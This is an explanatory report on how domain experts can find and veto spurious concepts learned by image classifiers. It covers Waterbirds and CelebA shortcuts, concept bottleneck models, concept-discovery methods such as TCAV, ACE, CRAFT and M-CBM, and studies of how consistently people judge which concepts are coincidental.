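# Human veto over the concepts a vision network has learned

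## What does it mean to veto a learned concept?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Nobody specifies which visual properties it should use. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a collection of example images, and in the process the network learns to represent properties that help, such as the shape of a beak, the texture of fur or a stretch of open water. A concept, here, is any such property that a person can also recognise. Some concepts belong to the thing that the label names, but others only tend to appear in the same pictures, and a classifier that relies on those will fail on pictures that show one without the other.

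A veto is a person's decision that a network may not rely on a given concept for a given task, together with the technical change that enforces the decision. This person, the operator, is often a domain expert, such as an ornithologist or a radiologist, who does not write code. This report uses the word "veto" for convenience. Researchers write about removing, disabling or forgetting concepts, or about "debugging" a model, and a brief search for "veto" found no established proposal by that name.

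### How a coincidence gets into a classifier

Much of this research uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset built to study this failure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They started with Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200 or CUB), a collection of bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and pixel-level outline. They called seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and all other birds "landbirds", cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each group appears on its matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

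Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training images. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts the label from the background is right on 95% of these images, so minimising the average error does little to make the network use the bird instead. Water background is then a spurious concept, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no warranted connection with it.

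Sagawa and colleagues split the test images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model handled worst. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would get 50%. The average hides this gap because it weights the groups by their share of the training data. Training accuracy didn't reveal the gap either, because the network classified every training image correctly. A large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions without learning what they have in common. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

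Waterbirds is a clean test, but it is synthetic. It also has some labelling errors, so small differences between methods on the original dataset deserve little weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes separate results for a version with corrected labels. MetaShift (Liang and Zou, 2022) is more natural. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses a version with 2,738 ordinary training photographs, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the animal tends to match the setting, indoors or outdoors. One network that Enouen and Galhotra trained on it scored 80.9% on average and 52.4% on its worst group.

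The problem also arises in datasets that weren't chosen to provoke it, such as ImageNet, the 1,000-class dataset on which most vision networks have trained. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), people judged five important features for each class, 5,000 class-feature pairs in all, and marked 630 as spurious, spread over 357 classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) broke up a network's representation differently and found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The two counts are not directly comparable, but both suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of ImageNet classes have at least one spurious feature.

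### A veto in miniature

Most classifiers end in a readout layer, usually a linear one. A linear readout computes the score for a class by multiplying each score from the earlier layers by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of understandable concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Each input to its readout is therefore a named concept, and an operator can read the weight given to it.

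Suppose such a model tells waterbirds from landbirds with three concepts:

Score = 1.0 × beak + 2.0 × water + 1.5 × boat − 0.9

Here "beak" stands for the hooked beak of a seabird, and a positive score means "waterbird". The numbers are invented, but the mix of bird and background concepts is realistic. In one of the models that Enouen and Galhotra trained on Waterbirds, the strongest concepts for the waterbird class included "hooked seabird beak", "beach" and "sea". The operator reads the list, decides that water is not evidence of what kind of bird this is, and sets the weight of "water" to 0.

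| Photograph | Beak | Water | Boat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a lake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Waterbird in a forest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Landbird over open water | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Landbird in a harbour | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The veto corrects the model's mistake on the landbird over open water, which the model had called a waterbird with a score of 1.1 and now scores at −0.9. The score for the landbird in the harbour drops from 2.3 to 0.3, so the model still calls it a waterbird. Boats mostly appear where there is water, so the boat score still gives the model part of the forbidden information. This is one reason why many proposals retrain the network after the deletion.

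The first row shows a drawback of the veto. The waterbird on the lake keeps its correct label, but its margin shrinks from 2.1 to 0.1 because the model relied on water for most of its evidence. If the bird had turned its head a little, so that the beak scored 0.8, the model would have been right before the veto (1.9) and wrong after it (−0.1).

### Grounds for a veto

The reason for vetoing the water concept is that its link to waterbirds is a coincidence. Whoever assembled the data put most waterbirds on water, and a different collection would break the link. This reason is the easiest to defend because new data can settle whether it is correct. If the link is a coincidence, accuracy on unusual combinations, such as waterbirds on land, should rise when the network stops using the concept.

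An operator may also forbid a concept because it tracks a protected group. The usual vision benchmark is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits used to test whether a network can tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found 94.8% average accuracy on this task but 41.1% on the worst group. The link between gender and hair color in that dataset is also something of a coincidence, so both grounds for a veto apply. Only the second applies in a task such as guessing from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse. If most surgeons in the population are men, gender will keep predicting the answer in new data, and a network that uses it may lose accuracy when someone forbids it. The objection is that the network treats a female surgeon worse because of other people's careers, and greater accuracy does not remove that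 objection.

The remaining reason to veto a concept is that it should not influence the decision, even though it predicts well and does not wrong any group. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model meant to set priorities among pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission to hospital. This was true in the records because asthmatic patients had received better care from the start. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needs that care, it would have ranked patients in greater danger as safer. More data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, so only someone who knew how the records came about could see that the model should not use it in this way.

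These grounds require different evidence, and the standard benchmarks mostly test the first. Calling a concept "spurious" is also partly a judgement about the task. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a concept that looks spurious because they know it will hold up in practice. For example, an ornithologist might reasonably keep some background cues if the camera only records one lake.

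### Four steps

Every proposed method has to find the concepts the network has learned, show them to the operator in a form she can understand, collect her judgement, and enforce it. The methods differ greatly in how they carry out each step.

*ESCAPE* (2023) is an interactive tool for analysing a classifier's systematic errors. In a trial on images of cats and dogs, the tool had already extracted a set of concepts and plotted how strongly each was associated with either animal. An expert opened the concept "grass" and saw a gallery of images containing grass beside a bar chart showing that grass was associated more with dogs than with cats. He judged it to be a background concept with a strong bias toward dogs and pressed a button to debias it. The tool offered up to 413 images containing the concept for use in the correction, and he chose 200, the point where the curve of expected benefit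 began to flatten. The expert decided only whether to debias the concept and how strongly, and the software did the rest.

A failure at an early step undoes the later ones. For instance, the display methods behind *Salient ImageNet* (2021) rely on heatmaps that mark where in an image a feature is active. The paper acknowledges that heatmaps may miss signals with no particular location, such as gender or race, so the concepts most likely to need a veto because of bias may be among the hardest to show. The form of the judgement also matters. Enouen and Galhotra ask for one yes or no per concept for the whole task, which is quick but doesn't let the operator say that a concept is legitimate evidence for one class and a coincidence for another.

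### What a veto is not

Concept bottleneck models already allow another kind of intervention, in which an expert corrects a wrong concept score for one image. If the model has missed a lesion on a scan, a radiologist can mark it as present, and the diagnosis may change from benign to malignant. This test-time intervention repairs one prediction, but Enouen and Galhotra object that it does not fix a flaw in the model's reasoning, which comes back with the next image. It also does not suit the error in the bird example. The landbird over open water correctly has a water score of 1, because there is water in the picture, so the operator would have to enter a false score to fix the prediction. The error is in the weight of 2.0, which a veto changes.

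A second neighbour asks people to mark irrelevant pixels. Ross and colleagues let an annotator supply a mask A for each training image n, with A<sub>nd</sub> = 1 wherever input dimension d (for an image, a pixel value) ought not to matter. They then train the network on the following loss, in which y is the true label, ŷ the predicted probability and θ the network's parameters:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

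The first term rewards right answers, and the last is ordinary regularisation, which keeps the parameters small. The middle term is new. Its derivative measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, and the penalty pushes this derivative toward zero wherever the mask is 1. The factor λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their test case, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey patch to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An unconstrained network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With masks marking the patches for the penalty, test accuracy recovered to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on unaltered digits. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked inputs because human annotations may be imprecise.

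Masks work well for a patch in a corner. Water is harder because it occupies different pixels in every photograph, so the annotator has to mark it again each time. In a toy problem with coloured squares, Ross and colleagues needed masks for about a thousand images, or for 50 if every training batch included some of them. They also acknowledge that masks are difficult to specify when single inputs mean nothing to a person. The main argument for moving from pixels to concepts is that some coincidences have no region of their own. If the misleading cue is an object's colour and the legitimate evidence is its shape, both occupy the same pixels, and no mask can separate them. *Right for the Right Concept* (2021) showed this with artificial scenes of geometric objects, where explanations in terms of objects and their properties exposed confounders that visual explanations alone could not.

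Finally, automatic debiasing doesn't require an operator to inspect what the network has learned. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. It needs the group of every training image, so someone must have thought to label the backgrounds beforehand. JTT ("just train twice") needs group labels only for tuning. It trains once, then trains again with more weight on the images it got wrong the first time. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 86.7% for JTT and 91.4% for group DRO.

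Those are strong results, and anyone who proposes a veto only to improve worst-group accuracy has to account for them. But the automatic methods protect groups only as the benchmark defines them. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of one competitive method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%. More importantly, an automatic method doesn't let anyone decide which concepts the network should use, so a doctor who knows why asthma looks protective has no way to apply that knowledge.

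### Where the idea came from

The veto comes from work on text. In their survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trace it to EluciDebug, a system by Kulesza and colleagues that sorted email into work and personal. EluciDebug showed users the words behind each decision and let them raise or lower the words' weights directly. Users could do this because the system used a simple word-counting model. Its designers also set out principles for such tools, including that users should be able to reverse their changes easily and that the system should always honour their feedback. According to Teso and colleagues, no general method yet satisfies all of these principles.

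Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extended the idea to any classifier and called it explanatory interactive learning. Their procedure, CAIPI, picks an example, predicts its label, and shows the user which components (words in a document, regions in a picture) drove the prediction. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the user names the components that should not have counted. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example with the same label but with those components randomised or replaced. Retraining on these copies teaches the model that the components do not matter. A limitation is that the user judges only one prediction at a time.

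Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) moved from correcting predictions to correcting the model's features with *FIND*, short for "feature investigation and disabling". They argued that many small corrections to single predictions can together make a model worse, and cannot fix problems that stay hidden in its parameters. Their text classifiers condensed each document into 30 learned features, which a readout layer turned into class probabilities. For each feature, they drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly and asked ten crowd workers which class, if any, the cloud suited. They disabled a feature if the majority of workers disagreed with how the model used it.

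The mechanism is a mask on the readout layer:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W}\odot\mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here **f** holds the 30 feature values, **W** the weights, **b** the constants and **p** the class probabilities. **Q** starts as a grid of ones the same size as **W**, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Setting column i of **Q** to zero disconnects feature i from every class. The researchers then froze the part of the network that computes the features and retrained the readout with **Q** in place. This is the same as setting the water weight to 0 and then letting the remaining weights adjust. Teso and colleagues class FIND as a hard constraint, unlike the penalty that Ross and colleagues add.

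FIND worked well where the workers could see the problem. On the surgeon-and-nurse biographies, they disabled about 11 of the 30 features, and the measured gap between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. In another test, a model learned to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts partly by the names of frequent posters. Disabling about 14 features lowered its macro F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the classes) from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere, as one would hope if the model now relied less on those names.

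The same procedure made gender bias worse in abusive language detection. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because the abuse was relevant. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one annotator disable every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. Bias fell on most measures, but macro F1 also fell, by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on a second one. The annotator could only switch a whole feature on or off, so they could not remove its response to gender while keeping its response to abuse.

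## How are a network's concepts found and shown to a person?

An operator can only veto a concept she knows about, so her veto is limited by the list of concepts she is given. In a concept bottleneck model, someone usually wrote that list before training, but an ordinary network has no such list. For each image, it computes hundreds or thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. Most methods therefore look for concept directions, which are combinations of activations that grow together when a concept is present.

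### Testing a concept that a person names

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) starts with a concept that a person suspects a network uses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with the example of zebras. An analyst who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes collects photographs of striped things (around 30 can be enough) and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept direction **v** is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

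For a zebra photograph x with activations f(x), let h be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. In the three-concept bird model above, moving along the water input raises the waterbird score by 2.0 per unit in every photograph, so water would get a TCAV score of 1. It would also get a score of 1 if its weight were only 0.01, because TCAV uses only the sign of S(x). Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the size.

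Even photographs with nothing in common yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically refit the classifier 500 times against different random photographs and accept the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They also sort images by how well each one matches the direction, which can expose a bias in the analyst's examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were all pinstripes.

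TCAV works for almost any concept a person can illustrate, including gender and race, but someone has to think of the concept first.

### Automatic discovery

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this requirement with an algorithm called ACE. They took 50 images of a class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They enlarged every segment to the network's input size, ran it through the network, and grouped segments with similar activations by k-means clustering. ACE then discards segments far from their cluster's centre and computes a TCAV score for each cluster. The operator sees each concept as a handful of image segments, with no name for the concept.

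People found these clusters coherent. When participants saw six segments, five from one cluster and one from elsewhere, they picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the clusters. On average, 56% of participants described a cluster with the most popular word or a synonym. ACE also found a good candidate for a veto, since the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues checked, 48 contained a jersey.

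ACE assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, although a segment can easily show both fur and grass. The main alternative to clustering, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), is matrix factorisation, which allows such mixtures. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, gave this approach an influential form. They start with the images that the network assigns to a class, whether rightly or wrongly, because leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias. They take random crops of these images and put the activations into a matrix **A** with one row per crop. All entries are zero or positive. CRAFT then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to **A**:

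$$(\mathbf{U},\mathbf{W}) = \underset{\mathbf{U}\ge 0,\;\mathbf{W}\ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{A}-\mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The double bars denote the total squared difference between the entries. Each of the r columns of **W** is a concept direction, and each row of **U** lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Since r is small, the factorisation has to describe thousands of crops with a few recurring concepts. No entry may be negative, so concepts can only be added. A crop might be 0.7 parts fur and 0.4 parts grass, but never fur minus grass, which would mean little to a person. For the class "chain saw", the method produced six concepts that Fel and colleagues read as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of a chain saw, so an operator would probably want to ask about them.

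A concept that people recognise need not affect the decision, so CRAFT also estimates importance. It multiplies the amount of each concept i by a random factor M<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and lets the rest of the network compute the class score Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

$$S_i^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

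M<sub>∼i</sub> stands for the factors of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance when those stay fixed and only concept i changes. For the waterbird on the lake in the earlier table, the score becomes M<sub>beak</sub> + 2M<sub>water</sub> − 0.9. A uniform random factor has variance 1/12, so the beak contributes 1/12 and the water 4/12, and the indices are 0.2 and 0.8. In a real network, concepts interact, and each concept's index includes its interactions. Fel and colleagues found that deleting concepts in order of their indices lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of their TCAV scores.

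If a concept looks like a jumble, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the parts. It can also draw a separate heat map for each concept. This helped explain why a network had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map showed where the network had responded, but CRAFT identified the two concepts involved as dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

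Fel and colleagues tested whether such displays help people predict a network's decisions on new images. On a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants in the last of three sessions were right 95.5% of the time with CRAFT, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% with no explanation. On a harder task, telling kit foxes from red foxes, they were right 49.4% of the time with CRAFT and 58.8% with no explanation. A display that reveals a bias in one classifier can evidently fail to help people on another problem, or even make their predictions less accurate.

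### Putting names to features

Much recent work extracts concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vision network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary can have thousands of features, and identifying each one from image patches would be tedious, so researchers have automated the naming.

One way to name features that takes little computation uses CLIP, a model that places images and matching texts close together in one space. If the features come from CLIP, a program can compare each feature's direction with the position of every word in a vocabulary and use the nearest word as its name. The name can only be as good as the vocabulary, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that it may not describe anything visible.

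The alternative is to show a multimodal language model the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. This allows any description, but the images usually share several things. If a feature responds to hooked beaks, most of its top images will probably also show water, and the language model may label the feature "water". This error is particularly bad for a veto, because an operator trying to stop the network from relying on water would remove the beak feature and leave any reliance on water in place.

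Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested how well such names predict which images activate a feature. They gave a proposed name to a language model, GPT-4.1, asked it which of up to 200 unseen images showed the concept, and compared its answers with the images on which the feature was active. Earlier studies checked names against CLIP similarity, which cannot establish whether a name predicts the feature's activity. Random answers score 50% on their F1 measure. With the best settings, names for autoencoder features scored between about 67% and 71% on synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite images.

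Those scores are better than chance but too low for an operator to trust a name on its own. Wrong names may not be the only cause, since some features may have no short name at all. When Meissen and colleagues used directions trained on known facial attributes, the automatic names scored 85.2% and the true names 88.2%, so the procedure worked well when the direction represented something simple. GPT-4.1 also produced most of the names that it later judged, which could hide mistakes it makes consistently.

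Raising the number of example images from 1 to 24 improved the score on faces from 48.2% to 60.9%. Using only the most strongly activating images, which is the usual practice, lowered the score on tissue slides and satellite images. For example, one feature for pale staining of tissue may respond most strongly to empty slides. An operator who looks at only the top few images could be misled in the same way.

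### The MIT method of 2026

De Santis and colleagues at MIT use automatic naming to turn a trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model. Their method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the classifier itself. Earlier bottleneck models often took theirs from a language model that had no access to the classifier, and some of the proposed concepts were useless, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions.

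The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and removes features that are almost never active. GPT-4.1 then names each remaining feature from ten images that activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 is not allowed to use class names, and a separate program merges names with the same meaning. Next, GPT-4.1 marks each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the original network's activations, and a sparse linear readout predicts the class from the new layer's scores.

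De Santis and colleagues include the annotation step, even though the autoencoder already has a feature for each concept, because a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what the feature does. Training a new layer on the named concepts makes each concept's score match its name more closely. However, the operator then inspects a new model built on the old network, and vetoing a concept in the new model does not change the original classifier.

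To keep explanations short, they limit how many concepts a decision mainly depends on. A concept's contribution to a class is the size of its score times its weight, and they tune the readout until five concepts on average account for at least 95% of the total contribution. The table gives test accuracy at that setting.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier bottleneck tested |
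|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Naming and annotation cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. For a veto, the operator's time would matter more than this cost, because they would have to look through 2,648 concepts.

M-CBM makes it easy to test a deletion. In one misclassified skin image, the model had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. More worryingly, some concepts for ordinary moles had names related to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole left slight artefacts in the image, which GPT-4.1 over-interpreted. An operator worried about racial bias would naturally veto such a concept, and might disable a feature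 unrelated to skin tone.

Even with this list, "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of," as De Santis told MIT News (*Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*). When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the resulting models were still far more accurate than chance. This happens because of leakage, which means that the scores carry information not described by their names. Limiting each decision to about five concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. The operator also can't inspect the layer that scores the concepts, only the readout, so a "hooked beak" score could depend on water without the operator knowing.

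Another recent pipeline, described in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), automates part of the operator's decision. A language model scores the discovered concepts, with instructions to give high scores only to those that are visible, useful for telling classes apart, and free of shortcuts such as backgrounds. The pipeline then discards the low-scoring concepts. This shortens the list, but an expert with knowledge the language model lacks, as in the asthma case, never sees the discarded concepts.

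### What the operator sees

A typical entry on the list has a name, a row of top-activating images or patches, and perhaps a heat map. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) point out that top images alone do not show which property a concept responds to. A row of yellow-headed birds could stand for the head, the colour or the species. Their system, VisCoIN, connects the concept scores to an image generator, so the operator can turn a concept up or down and watch the picture change. If only the head becomes yellower, she knows the concept is the yellowness of the head.

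This should work best for properties that can be added to or removed from an image. Meissen and colleagues tried a related technique, giving the language model pairs of generated images that differed in one concept. This improved the concept names for synthetic faces, where a hat or glasses can be removed, but made them worse for tissue slides and satellite images. They ask what the counterpart of "open water" would look like. Water backgrounds may therefore be among the harder concepts to show this way.

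Other tools let the operator build the concepts herself. Zhao, Xu and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, argue that patches close together in a network's activation space need not form a concept meaningful to people. Their tool, ConceptExtract, places similar image patches near each other on a map and can colour them by how accurate the network is on each. If a user notices that errors cluster in tree shadows, for example, she can label some patches "shadow" and others "not shadow". A small network learns from these labels and scores the remaining patches from 0 to 1, and the user corrects its confident mistakes until it identifies shadow well enough. The tool can then compute TCAV scores for "shadow" and compare how several models perform in shadowed areas.

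*ESCAPE*, the tool with the debiasing button, starts from the classifier's errors. The operator picks two classes, say cats and dogs, and selects a group of similar images. The tool sorts them into four panels by true and predicted class, so she can easily see that the cats mistaken for dogs are sitting on grass, like many of the real dogs. She clicks on a patch of grass, the tool adds the most similar patches, and she names this group of patches as a concept. A chart then plots the concept's bias toward one class against its influence on the errors.

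The name a person gives a concept may be too narrow. One expert defined a concept from pictures of cages, which the researchers had deliberately linked to cats. The images that matched it best also contained tiles, leashes and floor rugs, so the network had apparently learned something more like "stripes or a grid".

The debiasing button uses the average activation vector of the chosen patches, **v**<sub>c</sub>, as the concept direction. From the vector **v**<sub>i</sub> of each selected training image, it subtracts the part that lies along this direction:

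$$\mathbf{v}_i' = \mathbf{v}_i - \frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}{\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

On a dataset with an exaggerated link between dogs and grass, treating 200 images removed about half of the measured association and raised accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. On the original data, treating 400 images removed only 10.9% of the association, and accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.7%. The button changes some training examples but does not disconnect grass from the decision, so it is weaker than a veto in the sense used here.

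### An agent that runs experiments

SAIA, which Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, creates new images to test what a classifier depends on, whereas the methods above all look for concepts in existing images or activations. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an explanation, such as "the classifier responds to teddy bears in educational settings". It then writes programs that generate or edit images and record the classifier's scores. Once it has settled on an explanation, a second stage generates new images with and without the supposed cue. If the scores do not differ as predicted between the two sets, the cycle starts again. In the teddy bear case, the high scores occurred when a child was playing with the bear, so the next round tested that explanation. Most runs end after two to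 four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 recognition models they had built with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler automated methods, but the advantage was moderate. When the planted dependency was strong, a language model judged SAIA's description closer to the truth in about 60% of paired comparisons. On widely used models, SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

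People must decide whether a dependency that SAIA reports is harmful. SAIA's output is a sentence, with no feature or direction that an operator could switch off. She could get a direction from TCAV by using generated images with and without the cue as the two example sets. This would let her act on a concept that was flagged automatically.

### Concepts that never reach the list

For a veto, what a method leaves out matters more than how neat its explanations look.

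| Method | Why a concept can stay off the list |
|---|---|
| TCAV | Nobody thinks of testing it |
| ACE | It appears in too few images to form a cluster, or has no segment of its own |
| CRAFT | More common patterns use up the fixed number of directions |
| M-CBM | Its feature is rarely active, or has been given the wrong name |
| ConceptExtract | The user doesn't recognise it among the patches |
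| *ESCAPE* | It causes no visible errors in the available images |
| SAIA | The agent stops at another explanation, or the generator cannot draw the cue |

Several of these methods handle rare cues poorly. ACE treats grass that appears in a single police-van photograph as noise, which is sensible for explaining the class as a whole. M-CBM prunes rarely active features as long as this lowers a measure of how well the remaining features preserve the network's predictions by no more than about 1%. That measure is an average, like average accuracy on Waterbirds, so a cue that decides only a few cases barely affects it.

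*ESCAPE* relies on errors, but if the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, a coincidence may hold in both and cause few errors. SAIA can avoid this problem by generating images of the missing combinations, but it has trouble with multiple cues. Li and colleagues built five models that responded to either of two attributes, such as a bench being wooden or being on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in only 20% of them, probably because it stopped after finding one. It also did worse on dependencies that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's own biases.

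There is little evidence on which method misses the fewest concepts. The closest 2026 comparison, by De Santis and colleagues, measured the accuracy of finished bottleneck models but did not count the concepts each had missed. Counting them requires models or data with known dependencies. *ESCAPE* did this on a small scale, with five planted associations and 22 participants. Half used the full tool, and the other half used a plain table of errors and a list of images. The link between cages and cats was found by 8 of the 11 people with the full tool and 2 of the 11 without it. Nobody using the tool found the weaker link between dogs and denim or sky blue. Overall, the concepts people named were mostly right (a precision of 0.75), but they found only 39% of those they should have found. The paper cites earlier work in which automatic methods also missed more than 60% of the coherent groups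 of errors. The 130 planted models would allow a larger test, but Li and colleagues did not run ACE or CRAFT on them.

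## Can people tell which concepts are coincidental?

The operator reviews each concept on the list and marks the ones the network may not use, which are then removed. The result therefore depends on how well people make this decision. Few researchers have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from a small study of which concepts people mark and several larger studies of what people notice.

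### Two operators, one model

Enouen and Galhotra ran six debugging sessions with computer science graduate students, each of whom reviewed two kinds of concept bottleneck model on both Waterbirds and MetaShift. One, PIP-Net, learns concepts as recurring image patches. For each concept, the student saw the ten training patches that activated it most and could open three full images that showed where it was active. The other, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, scores images against written phrases, and the student saw only the phrases, such as "lake" or "olive crown".

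The researchers trained each model three times from different random starting points, so two students reviewed each copy. Their average agreement was as follows.

| Form of the concept | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 97.9% | 82.4% |
| Written phrases | 51.4% | 44.8% |

Enouen and Galhotra do not say how they calculated agreement, so these figures are hard to interpret. Suppose two people review 20 concepts, each marks 6, and 4 of the marks coincide. They made the same decision on 16 of the 20 concepts, which is 80% agreement. Counting only the 8 concepts that at least one of them marked, they agreed on 4, which is 50%. If the published figures count all decisions, the students agreed on the phrases about as often as two people tossing coins would. If the figures count only marked concepts, the students did better than it looks. The patch figures could also make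 the reviewers' agreement look better than it was if they count all decisions. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, and two people can agree on many obvious bird parts while disagreeing on every hard case.

Even so, the gap between patches and phrases is large, and the instructions may explain it. For patches, the students had to mark concepts that did not focus on the correct object, which they could mostly decide by looking. For phrases, they had to mark whatever seemed "irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction", which requires some idea of which features should matter. A phrase also comes without a picture to clarify its meaning. The strongest concepts for cats in one MetaShift model included "bookcase" and "mouse". A bookcase is clearly part of a room, but a mouse could be prey, a toy or a computer mouse. In Waterbirds, "tree-clinging-like body" describes a bird's shape and hints at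 its surroundings.

The patch question is easier partly because people only have to judge whether the patch lies on the bird. A patch that does will pass even if the network is responding to light reflected from the water.

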